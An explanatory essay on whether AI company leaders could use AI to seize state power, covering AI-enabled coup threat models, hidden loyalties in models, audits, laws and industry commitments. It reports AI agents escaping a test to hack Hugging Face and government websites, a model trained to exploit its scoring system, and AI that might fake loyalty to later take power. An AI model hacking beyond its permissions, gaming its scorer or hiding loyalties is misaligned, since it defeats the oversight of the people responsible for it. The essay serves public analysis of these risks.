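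Judging the founders also requires guessing what would have happened without them. Rockefeller's foundation paid for work that led to a yellow fever vaccine, which has protected hundreds of millions of people. Other people might have developed it later, just as other companies would have sold kerosene and cars. Judging the harms, such as those in Myanmar, requires the same guess. A critic who blames a founder for all the harm but credits others with the benefits is not making a fair comparison.

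AI may also differ from oil and telephones in ways that make history a poor guide, such as how quickly a company can pull ahead. Standard Oil kept most of its market for about 30 years before the courts broke it up, and AT&T for much longer. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, warns that once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. Courts would then have much less time to respond.

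AI also has a wider range of uses than earlier founders' products. Rockefeller could raise the price of lamp oil, but AI can give medical advice and write software for banks. Earlier founders also depended on people who could refuse to work for them. Ford raised wages because workers kept leaving and accepted a union because they went on strike, and the East India Company fell after its soldiers mutinied. A leader whose AI could do most of the work would have less to fear from a strike. Other differences make AI company leaders look less dangerous. None of them has close to Standard Oil's 90% market share, and journalists and governments are watching them much earlier than they watched Facebook.

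The cases give little support to the idea that a founder's public aim can replace outside checks. Most of the founders delivered much of what they promised, and several did great good. But their promises rarely protected people left out of them, such as the miners at Ludlow or the Rohingya. Founders also got around checks they disliked. Rockefeller got a charter from New York when Congress wouldn't give him one, Ford bought out the shareholders who had sued him, and Google created non-voting shares.

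The limits that lasted came from people whom the founder could neither buy out nor avoid, such as judges, striking workers and customers who wanted their money back. These people usually acted after the damage was done, sometimes decades later. The founders who accepted limits early did so while their inventions were still cheap to run and had made nobody rich, a stage AI companies have already passed.

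## Could a company leader turn control of AI into control of a country?

No AI company leader could seize a country today, because thousands of people would have to cooperate. Even the East India Company, which had its own army, lost India after its soldiers rebelled. Some researchers fear that this protection will weaken as AI takes over the work of soldiers, officials and employees. They worry that a small group could then seize the state in an AI-enabled coup, using AI in place of human supporters.

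### Why rulers need other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going.

Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But soldiers who join a coup risk prison or death if it fails, so they have to guess what everyone else will do. In established democracies, soldiers are mostly loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, which is why few officers attempt a coup.

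In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to act and avoided using force. Enough lawmakers got in to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The court that later removed him from office partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Machines trained to obey the president might have carried out the same orders without hesitating.

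AI could also weaken other forms of resistance. A general strike would not put pressure on a ruler whose machines could do the strikers' work. Forethought adds that the ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup. Those supporters would then have no more say than anyone else.

### Three things that would make a coup easier

Forethought's April 2025 report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. AI was then far from that level, though Claude Mythos has since narrowed the gap in hacking considerably. The report identifies three developments that would make a coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

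A loyal AI workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. People would press for military and government AI to obey the law, but leaders also have legitimate authority, and it is hard to decide in advance when an AI system should defy them. For example, a president and a court might disagree about whether an order is legal. A human soldier has to choose whom to believe, and many people would be reluctant to leave that choice to a machine. In a war or another emergency, a government might start using AI systems before anyone had settled when they should disobey.

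Heads of state would gain most from using AI to replace people who might object to an order, because they already command armies and ministries. A company leader could replace only the company's own employees this way.

An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while really serving someone else. Forethought thinks company executives are most likely to create one, since they control how the systems are made. In 2025 it judged that secretly giving a prominent model such a loyalty would be very difficult. It would have taken a lot of technical work, and the deception researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. Both obstacles could shrink if AI does most of the research and fewer people watch. But the tools for detecting hidden loyalties will also improve, and nobody knows whether detection or concealment will be ahead.

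Exclusive access to the best AI could arise because only a few companies can afford to build it, because one of them pulls far ahead, or because a government merges their projects. Within a company, it could arise because the strongest models are too dangerous for most employees to use. Chief executives might then exempt themselves from the restrictions.

Mythos is a mild example. For about two months, until Anthropic publicly released a similar model, the organisations with access to Mythos had hacking abilities that most others lacked. Restricting access was probably sensible, but any rule that keeps a dangerous ability from criminals also means that fewer people have it.

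A two-month advantage in AI did not give anyone control of a country, but Cotra argues that the same advantage could matter far more once AI is rapidly improving itself. The police and the army might then depend on one company to defend them, even against that company's own systems. She writes that people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

To take control of a country, company leaders would probably need both exclusive access to the best AI and hidden loyalties in military AI, since no army would knowingly accept weapons that a chief executive controlled. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties easier to create and harder for auditors with weaker tools to find.

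### What the estimates are worth

Some forecasters have put numbers on these dangers. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a writer who uses the name nonplus gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only a company leader make up about 8 percentage points of this. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gave a range of guesses in 2025 in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. The two sets of numbers answer different questions:

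| | nonplus | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fewer than 25 people control the future | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator |
| Estimate | 23% in all; 8% for company leaders alone | 2% to 20%, depending on the team member |
| Assumes | Superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend | AI does not itself take over |
| Method | Gut estimates and a simple model | Guesses |

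The assumptions make a large difference. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of doing what its controllers intend if it does, would reduce the 8% to 0.8 × 0.5 × 8%, or about 3%. The total would be somewhat higher if company leaders could also take control in other circumstances, such as with less capable AI.

Forecasters often produce such numbers by dividing a route into steps, guessing the chance of each and multiplying. Suppose a takeover requires five things to happen, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The result is 0.6^5, or about 8%. It would be about 3% if each chance were 50%, and about 17% if each were 70%. Few people could say whether an event like this has a 60% or a 70% chance, but using 70% for every step roughly doubles the answer. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide and that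 the model's inputs are gut estimates.

The forecasters also have no track record on AI-enabled coups, because nobody has ever carried one out. If a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days, we can check whether it rained on about 20 of them. We have no similar way to tell whether people who guess a 2% chance of a coup are better forecasters than people who guess 20%.

The 8% falls within the AI Futures Project's range, but this is weak confirmation because the range is wide and the forecasters are not independent. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's report, and Forethought's newsletter published nonplus's estimates.

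According to nonplus, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. A company leader acting alone is less likely to succeed because their own government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

### Why a company would struggle to do it alone

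Governments have police, courts and armies that AI companies lack. Officials can also cut off power to a large data centre or seize it, and it is hard to hide because it can use as much electricity as a city. Altman's and Amodei's companies mostly rent their computing capacity, and the owners could switch the machines off. Musk's and Pichai's companies have large data centres of their own but still depend on chips that other companies make.

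This protection would be weaker if the government came to depend on the same machines. Officials would hesitate to shut down a data centre that also ran hospitals, banks and air defences. They would have to act before the government became that dependent, and they might not see the danger in time.

A government can have the means to stop an AI company and still leave the company to oversee itself, and the record so far is not encouraging. On September 29, 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a commitment at the White House that they called "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises the commitment for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and giving no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. That same month, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the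 Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks that a government that is concerned enough should be able to stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves. It expects this to be much easier than making sure that AI has the right goals.

Rival companies are another obstacle. According to Cotra, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in AI capability for the last couple of years. If one of them tried something sinister, the others would have AI of similar ability to help detect and resist it. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that this competition makes a monopoly less likely, and that models anyone can download reduce the danger further. He wants AI companies to use their models to check one another's. He would reconsider his support for spreading AI widely if he came to believe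 a single model could pose a real risk of extinction.

Naam's argument depends on no company pulling far ahead of the others, which one might do if it automates AI research first. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* describes an internal OpenAI briefing, first reported by The Information in October 2026, in which Altman laid out three scenarios. In one, a company with self-improving AI gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman called that outcome "terrible" and preferred an international regulator, but he also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors.

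If a government stopped a company by taking it over, the government might end up with the company's power. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought this was the more likely danger, because a takeover would give the executive branch a great deal of control over what AI systems aim for. Amodei has a similar worry. In the September CBS interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could".

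### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. This showed that the government could punish a leading AI company for refusing its terms. A company with this designation can lose more than the military's own business, because other firms that sell to the military may stop using its products. But Anthropic kept its limits on how its AI could be used, and still had a record stock market listing in November.

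Anthropic couldn't defy the government on its own either. It needed a court to rule in its favour, which took about six months. It also couldn't stop the Pentagon from using AI for the same purposes, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had competing models. If Claude had been years ahead of them, Anthropic's refusal would have constrained the Pentagon much more, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to take over the company.

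Musk had more to bargain with in June 2025, when Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station and for which NASA had no ready American replacement. He withdrew the threat within hours. He may have had second thoughts or feared losing the contracts, so it's unclear who would have won. Still, the episode shows that a company leader can threaten to withhold something the state needs, and that the threat is more serious when the state has no other supplier.

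Neither dispute is a good test of whether a company could seize power, because Anthropic and Musk both acted in public and neither was trying to govern. Anthropic was limiting what the state could do, much as a soldier does by refusing an order. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would let a head of state rely less on people, so a company that refuses to supply them may make a coup harder.

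Critics can still ask why an unelected chief executive should decide what a democracy's army may do. Anthropic's best answer is that it was refusing a sale, not giving the army orders, because the army could buy from another company. This answer would no longer hold if there were no other seller.

### Power that nobody set out to take

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His example is a company that uses its products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base".

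A company leader could use AI's influence over its users to help decide an election, and so who commands the police. In the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden avoided a tie in the Electoral College by about 43,000 votes across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. Almost 12 million people voted in those states, so only about one in 500 of them would have had to switch sides to produce a tie. A chatbot might be able to change that many minds, but the leader could not be sure of the result, and the winner would not have to obey him. Musk's attempts to adjust Grok also suggest that such influence is hard to control precisely.

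In her article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar, who helped write the coup report, describes another possibility, in which power becomes concentrated without anyone seeking it. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and a company that refuses may lose customers to competitors. The displaced workers lose their wages and their ability to strike, and she argues that they would lose political power as a result.

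Governments could then come to depend more on the owners of AI. Suppose a government raises half its revenue from taxes on wages. If wages fall by half, it loses a quarter of its revenue unless it can tax something else. AI companies' profits would be an obvious choice, which would give politicians a reason to keep those companies happy. Officials might also rely on the companies' models for advice, and voters might rely on them for news. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar warned that this could end with "just a handful of people de facto controlling the political decisions that matter".

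Each of these steps could be legal and even popular, so there would be no plot for the police to uncover. But the process would give people more time to respond than a coup would. Displaced workers could still vote to tax AI companies and share out the money. A government that taxes a company heavily has some power over it, even if the government needs the revenue.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison. Some of their governments get so much money from oil that they need little from their citizens, and often give them little say in how the country is run. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a new source of wealth. However, oil did not replace Norway's workers, who could still go on strike, so the example is less reassuring about an economy in which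 AI does most of the work.

Another objection is that the public would prevent this, because almost nobody wants a handful of people to run the world. That is a good reason for hope, but people can bring about an outcome they all dislike. A manager who buys an AI system to save money, or a customer who chooses the cheapest product, has almost no effect on who governs the country. Millions of such decisions together do have an effect, and by the time it was obvious, the people who had gained most would have more money and better AI to defend their position with.

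### Where motives matter

A leader's motives matter most in a deliberate seizure of power, because somebody has to want it. The AI Futures Project assumes a power-hungry chief executive in its scenario and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. The fictional executive founded his company hoping to cure cancer and perhaps achieve immortality. His "nobler and baser motivations are in agreement" because he thinks the government will mismanage AI and he also likes being in control.

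The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of what any real leader would do. But it shows why a sincere wish to cure disease offers little protection. A leader who believes that delay causes deaths, and that he is more careful than anyone else, could think it his duty to keep the government out.

Self-interest might stop a company leader from trying to use AI to take control of a country, because an AI loyal to him would look the same from the outside as one that only pretends to be loyal so that it can later take power for itself. The AI Futures Project hopes this will deter people from trying. It should deter a cautious person, whether selfish or not, but it may not deter someone who is very sure of his own judgement.

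If a head of government wants help from an AI company, its leader can refuse, as Anthropic's did over surveillance, but another company might agree. Suppose that five companies could each provide what a president wants, and that each leader has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or 33%, which leaves the president a 67% chance of finding at least one willing company. Competition protects the public from a single powerful company, but it also gives the president more companies to ask.

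A leader's motives matter least if power concentrates gradually. Even if Amodei gave away 80% of his fortune, as he has promised, Claude would still replace the same workers. The money might help some of them, but it would not restore their ability to strike. A leader could probably do more by supporting taxes and rules that apply to every company, because a company that held back alone would mostly just lose customers to the others.

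## Which outside checks exist, and do they bind?

Rules that bind every company matter more than one leader's restraint, because a company that holds back alone mostly loses customers to the others. California and the European Union already have such rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. How far any check limits an AI company leader depends on who can invoke it, what it can compel, and whether it has ever stopped a leader from doing something. Most AI laws try to prevent accidents and misuse, and few legal tools limit how much power one company or person can hold.

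| Check | Who can invoke it | What it can compel | Record by December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The state attorney general | Published safety plans, incident reports, fines | In force for 11 months; cannot block a model | Safety |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The state attorney general | Much the same, with faster reports | Not yet in force | Safety |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | State officials | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | Not yet in force | Safety |
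| AI Act (EU) | The European Commission | Documents, tests, large fines, withdrawal of a model | Enforceable since August | Safety |
| Antitrust law | Governments and injured rivals | Damages, new contract terms, break-ups | Broke up Standard Oil and AT&T; failed against Meta | Market power |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Four nonprofits | A freeze on more capable models, if they win | Undecided | Safety |

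### The state laws

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which matters because a leader who wanted to misuse AI would probably use an internal model.

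California's SB 53 lets each company decide how much its plan promises. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He expects companies to submit one document for the law and work from another. The promise the state can enforce may then be narrower than the one the public knows about. This doesn't prove bad faith, since any lawyer would advise caution about an enforceable promise.

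In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied it. Only the attorney general can take a company to court under SB 53, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earned every 15 minutes in the year to September.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will add independent audits, which could show whether companies follow their plans. The audits begin in 2028, and Amodei thinks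 powerful AI could arrive in 2027.

Congress could override all three laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to stop states from regulating AI, but the idea has returned in the debate over a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a bipartisan draft in June 2026, the same week that OpenAI published its own proposal. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. According to The Indian Express, some senators are considering a stronger power that would let courts block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. The Democrats' midterm victory makes a federal law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

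### Europe

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1 billion. The Act has stricter rules for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their makers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

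The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so older privacy cases are better evidence of whether European regulators can stop an AI company. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks while the company added privacy controls. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court to stop Musk's social network, X, from training Grok on Europeans' posts. X suspended the practice within days and soon agreed to make the suspension permanent.

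Both regulators acted quickly because they could seek a halt before the underlying dispute was settled. But they only changed how companies used data, and neither stopped anyone from building a more powerful model. A company can also avoid some European rules by keeping its best model for its own use.

### Whistleblowers

To help the authorities learn of catastrophic dangers, SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report one. Large companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

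California's SB 53 protects an employee who gives a warning but doesn't make anyone act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that employees had warned OpenAI's managers months earlier that it wasn't monitoring new models adequately during testing. The employees were told that the tests had to move fast to meet the release schedule. They could have gone to the attorney general, but he had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests.

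Publicity has sometimes restrained AI companies where the law could not. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is the main legal tool that directly addresses companies' power, but it is slow. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) explains that the US government lost its case against Meta partly because the market had changed since it sued in 2020. By the time of the ruling, the judge thought Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube over short videos. Many observers concluded that such cases take too long for technology that changes quickly, and AI changes faster than social media did.

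Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from pulling far ahead by building better AI, as long as it doesn't unfairly shut out its rivals. The law is more useful against exclusive deals. In August 2025, Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI for integrating ChatGPT into iPhones. They claimed that ChatGPT had at least 80% of the chatbot market and that the deal gave OpenAI user prompts that no competitor could get, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Musk's xAI sues Apple and OpenAI, escalating billionaire's tech feud* (2025). If Musk won, Altman would lose some market power, but much of what he lost might go to Musk.

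Antitrust law can also make it harder for AI companies to slow down. If competitors agree to delay better products, a court may treat them as a cartel. A government could solve this by ordering the delay or exempting safety agreements, though companies might use an exemption to protect their profits.

### The lawsuits to halt development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The nonprofits argue that the companies are endangering the public and interfering with other people's computers. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, which also covers business practices that are unlawful for other reasons. The complaint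 quotes the company leaders' warnings as evidence.

Under this law, a private group can sue only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. But a judge would still have to decide what counts as "more capable" and whether a court, rather than a legislature, should freeze an industry. Even if the nonprofits won, DeepSeek and other companies could continue.

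State governments have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request is still pending. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models when it responded to Florida, so the pause isn't evidence that the state forced the company to stop.

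### The White House commitments

The voluntary measures cover more of what happens inside the companies than the laws do, but nobody can enforce them. The "morally binding" commitment of September 29, 2026, is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed it for their companies, each of which agreed to four measures:

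- controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, during training as well as after release
- an internal team to make sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor to assess them
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and considered it better than companies assessing only their own work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). At SpaceX, though, the reports will go to directors on a board that Musk controls.

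OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt that companies will promptly disclose their own failures. Görgen recounts that the company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox, and left the case off a list of incidents it published days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents.

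### Amodei's plan to slow down

The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei that AI was advancing too fast. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress; and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and Altman promised to match it.

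Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have office space at Anthropic and access to many of its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require limited redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

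METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to do anything. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and a company that disliked one evaluator's conclusions might choose a more lenient one next time. A law could fix this by having a public body assign the evaluators. The supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, to whom Amodei has compared the evaluators, have legal powers, and banks can't choose them.

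On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and slower overall development. It would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

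The waiting period would matter most when AI was improving fastest. If a company takes a year to develop each model, a three-month wait adds 25%. If AI can build its own successor in a month, the same wait quadruples the time to four months. However, somebody would have to decide which models are "much more capable", and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Some critics of the plan worry about power, and others worry about delay. Nadella supports a deliberate pace but warned against letting a few companies control oversight. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, fears that safety rules could protect the leading companies' commercial advantage. Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown and argues that companies already have good reasons to make their products safe. His argument is stronger for harms that drive customers away than for harms to people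 who aren't customers.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI held back a planned release in September. These delays show that leaders can sometimes stop themselves, but no one else imposed them.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

Altman and Brockman made their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, reasoning that people could lose control of even an AI with good values if they no longer understood what it was doing. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

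OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct next word a probability pᵢ, then over N words:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Suppose a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

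This measure would be difficult to enforce. Models divide text into pieces in different ways, so scores aren't directly comparable unless companies agree on a common unit and use the same text. A model that saw the test text in training will also look better than it is. Diario TI reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same score even though one is much better at planning a cyberattack.

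Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A working limit would reduce accidents and also restrain company leaders' power, because no leader could use a system above it. But Altman and Brockman propose an agreement among the companies, while Amodei wants a law. If the companies set the limits, their leaders could also decide to raise them.

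### Rules against helping anyone seize power

Forethought recommends that companies write rules against coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic has done this in Claude's constitution, which lists a few things Claude must never do. One is to help a person or group try to take extreme and illegitimate control of society. Claude should also refuse to help with lesser abuses of power, as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic asks.

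Claude is supposed to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering how someone is gaining it, whether courts, voters or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude can help Anthropic win customers with a better product, for example, but shouldn't help the company hide dangers from regulators. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to undermine people's participation in civic life. That wording covers any use of the models, including OpenAI's own.

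Anyone can test whether the public version of Claude refuses to help plan a coup. But Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models and has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A leader who wanted to seize power would presumably use a private model without the constitution's restrictions, or retrain one to remove them. Outsiders could detect this only if they could examine the models the company uses internally and see who had changed them. METR's staff come closest to having that access at Anthropic, and they are there at the company's invitation.

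### Audits and shared access

A model could also obey the rules in every test and still have a hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the model itself, the data it learned from and the code used to train it. A 2025 Anthropic experiment led by Samuel Marks suggests why this access matters. The researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed.

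The main objection is that auditors may still miss a loyalty that a capable company has worked hard to hide. The three teams that succeeded knew there was something to find, and the model they audited was far weaker than today's models. An audit that finds nothing could then give a government false confidence that it can safely put the audited model in charge of weapons.

Forethought also wants companies to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has abilities nobody else can match. Courts and legislatures, as well as rival companies, could then use equally good AI to look for signs of a plot. But each additional user could misuse the system or let someone steal it, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos. A company could share the system only with carefully chosen institutions, but it would then decide which ones got access and could usually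 cut them off. Those institutions would have more protection if they had a legal right to the system and ran it on their own computers.

### Control by governments

Several governments could control the most powerful AI together. According to the transcript in Obsolete, Amodei first agreed on CBS in September to give up the technology to "the right combination of governments", then hesitated about "handing over" and settled on oversight or joint governance. Lovely objects that nobody would accept mere openness to government control from an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon. Lovely is right that Amodei made no commitment, but one company can't create such an arrangement by itself.

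Nuclear technology offers a precedent for joint control of AI. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together, and their joint company, Urenco, still operates under the three governments' supervision. None of them can secretly take the technology for itself as easily as a single owner could. But in the 1970s, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor copied designs that later helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. Joint control of AI would face the same risk of theft, and countries outside the agreement could race ahead while its members argued.

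Public ownership could mean anything from a few shares to a state-run laboratory. In 2021, Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their value in shares, which would go to American citizens. After ten years, citizens would own about 22% of each company (1 − 0.975^10). They would receive some of the wealth from AI, but not necessarily any control. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025 and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Ordinary shares in SpaceX would give the public even less influence because Musk holds most of the votes.

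A government that owned the AI labs outright could overrule their leaders, but it would also gain those leaders' power. If the US government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, the administration, which wanted fewer limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, could have appointed the person who decided whether to remove those limits. Anthropic could not have refused the administration's terms and then sued.

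Governments have checks that some companies lack, since voters can remove a president but nobody can remove Musk from SpaceX. These checks would protect people only if they also covered the AI. A legislature would need its own experts and access to the systems, and courts would need to be able to stop an illegal use before it became irreversible. Forethought advises governments not to put all AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no one person command enough military AI to carry out a coup. Such rules would have to be in place before any leader controlled the only advanced AI, because that leader would have little reason to accept them.
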